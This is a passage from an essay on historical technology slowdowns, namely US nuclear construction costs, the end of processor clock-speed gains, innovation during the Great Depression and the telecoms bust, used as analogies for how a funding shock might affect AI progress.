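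Researchers disagree about how widespread the rise in nuclear construction costs was. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that costs had also risen in France, which had a stable programme and standard designs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and reports much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied that the study left out interest paid during construction, which is large when projects run late, and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends.

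The causes are also disputed. Stricter safety rules added work and forced builders to change designs during construction, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the US cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. But the effects of rules and poor management are hard to separate, because a rule that changes a design during construction also creates more work for supervisors.

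In the three-way scheme, American nuclear construction is a case of slower growth, and its costs rose for long periods. The case is a warning that rules and the loss of experienced teams can hold back a technology, but reactor builders have fewer chances to learn from mistakes than AI developers do. Builders assemble each reactor on site over many years, while chip factories make millions of copies of the same design and AI researchers can run thousands of experiments in the time it takes to build one reactor.

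### Processor clock speeds

A technology can also stall while its industry has plenty of money. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 million steps a second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, a doubling about every two years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 billion, and only in short bursts. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about a year and a half.

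The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Making a transistor 30 percent smaller in each direction reduces C by about 30 percent. Engineers used to lower the voltage by 30 percent as well and raise the clock speed by about 43 percent. Each transistor then used half the power and took up half the area, so the chip ran no hotter.

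By the mid-2000s, chip-makers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the usual step to smaller, faster transistors halves each one's area but leaves its power use unchanged, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Chip-makers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

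Whether chip progress slowed in the mid-2000s depends on what we measure. Clock speed has grown far more slowly since then, but the number of transistors on a chip and the total number of calculations it could do kept rising. Programs whose steps have to run one after another gained much less from this. If a tenth of a program's work cannot be divided among processors, adding processors can never make it more than ten times faster. The slowdown in clock speed hardly affected neural networks, because most of their calculations can run simultaneously, and makers of graphics chips were already selling suitable hardware to gamers.

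Optical networks changed in a similar way at about the same time. According to Winzer, engineers could not have reached 100 billion bits a second just by flashing a laser faster, so most systems at that speed combine four slower signals in one beam.

In both industries, researchers worked around the obstacle because they had money and an alternative to spend it on. A funding shock would leave AI companies with less money and fewer alternatives. The stall in clock speeds is therefore better evidence about physical limits on AI than about a funding crash. The stall also shows that forecasters should choose a measure close to what they care about, since someone who judged computing by clock speed alone would have concluded that it had nearly stopped improving.

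### The Great Depression

Between 1929 and 1933 the US economy shrank by more than a quarter and thousands of banks failed. Yet the economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that productivity grew unusually fast between 1929 and 1941. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. It grew by about 2.3 percent a year over that period in the private economy outside farming, compared with about 2.0 percent in the 1920s.

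Field gives two main reasons. Governments kept building roads, which made transport and distribution more efficient, and manufacturers expanded their laboratories, increasing their research staff from about 11,000 in 1933 to nearly 28,000 in 1940. Overall spending therefore fell much more than research did, if research fell at all.

Later work has weakened Field's strongest claim. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) used better data on workers' skills and covered more industries, and concluded that productivity growth in the 1930s was not the fastest of the century. Estimates for the period also depend on the dates chosen, because by 1941 the United States was rearming and factories were busy again. Even so, a deep depression did not stop technical progress.

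Independent inventors, who had no company behind them, did worse. In *Crisis Innovation* (2020), Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti compared places where the banking crisis was more and less severe. Where it was more severe, these inventors, then the largest group, suddenly began to patent less, and the decline lasted. The remaining patents were better on average, so they received about as many citations in total as before. The crisis seems to have eliminated mostly weaker inventions and moved research towards large companies.

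These findings fit Field's, since companies could expand their laboratories while independent inventors lost access to money. A similar crisis in AI might hurt start-ups and university groups much more than Google or Microsoft. But citations can miss ideas that were never patented, and some of the inventors who gave up might have produced something important later.

The use of existing technology slowed more than research did. Noam's figures show that the number of US telephone lines fell for three years and grew by an average of only 0.5 percent a year over the 1930s, compared with 3.7 percent a year from 1920 to the end of the century. The shortfall equaled more than eight years of growth at the longer-run rate. Calls grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 4.2 percent, a loss of about four years of growth.

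The lasting effect on the economy as a whole was small at most, judging by how close Jones's pre-1929 trend line came to actual income in 1987.

### What separates the cases

The table compares features that might explain why some technologies recovered and others did not. Several entries simplify a disputed history.

| | Telecoms after 2000 | US nuclear power after the 1970s | Clock speeds after 2004 | US economy in the 1930s |
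|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Investors and lenders withdrew | Costs rose and orders collapsed | Chips became too hot | Banks failed and demand collapsed |
| Did the physical capital last? | Yes | Yes, but old reactors did not make new ones cheaper | Yes | Mostly |
| Did teams disperse? | Partly | Largely | No | Independent inventors did, but company laboratories grew |
| Did demand return? | It never fell | Not for new reactors, for about 30 years | It never fell | Yes, by 1941 |
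| Did another industry carry the inputs? | Yes, computer chips | Very little | Yes, graphics chips for games | Partly, with government spending on roads |
| Did rules tighten? | Not much | Yes | No | For banks, but not for research |
| Outcome | Little or no delay in traffic, but slower growth in capacity per fibre | Slower growth, with rising costs | Slower growth in clock speed, but not in transistor numbers | Little or no delay in productivity, but years of delay in telephone use |

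Durable equipment survived in all four cases, so its survival alone does not explain why some turned out well and others badly. It helped telecoms because customers wanted more of what the existing cables could provide. Old nuclear reactors kept producing electricity but did not lower the cost of building new ones. Surviving data centres would help AI companies serve customers and continue research, but would not by themselves restore the growth of compute.

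Demand and technical advances from other fields seem more important. Traffic kept growing through the telecom bust, and chips developed for other purposes later improved optical networks. American reactor builders had neither advantage. The loss of teams may also matter, but the evidence is weaker because telecoms also lost many people and traffic still grew.

In both cases of slower growth, the cause persisted. Transistors still leak current, and reactor builders faced strict rules and high costs long after the 1970s, so more money alone would not have restored the old trend in either case. In telecoms and the Depression, by contrast, the main problem was a temporary lack of money and customers, and the lasting damage was limited or hard to detect. These cases support treating a constant delay as the usual result of a temporary financial shock, and looking for a lasting obstacle before predicting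 slower growth.

But four cases prove very little. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the table contains at most four of them. Nuclear power is the only case in which demand disappeared, rules tightened and most teams dispersed, so we cannot tell from the table which of these caused the slowdown. The cases are also famous, and the table omits technologies that quietly faded after losing their funding.

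Only two of the four cases, telecoms and the Depression, began mainly as funding shocks. Even if half of all such shocks permanently slowed growth, there would be a one in four chance that neither of these two did.
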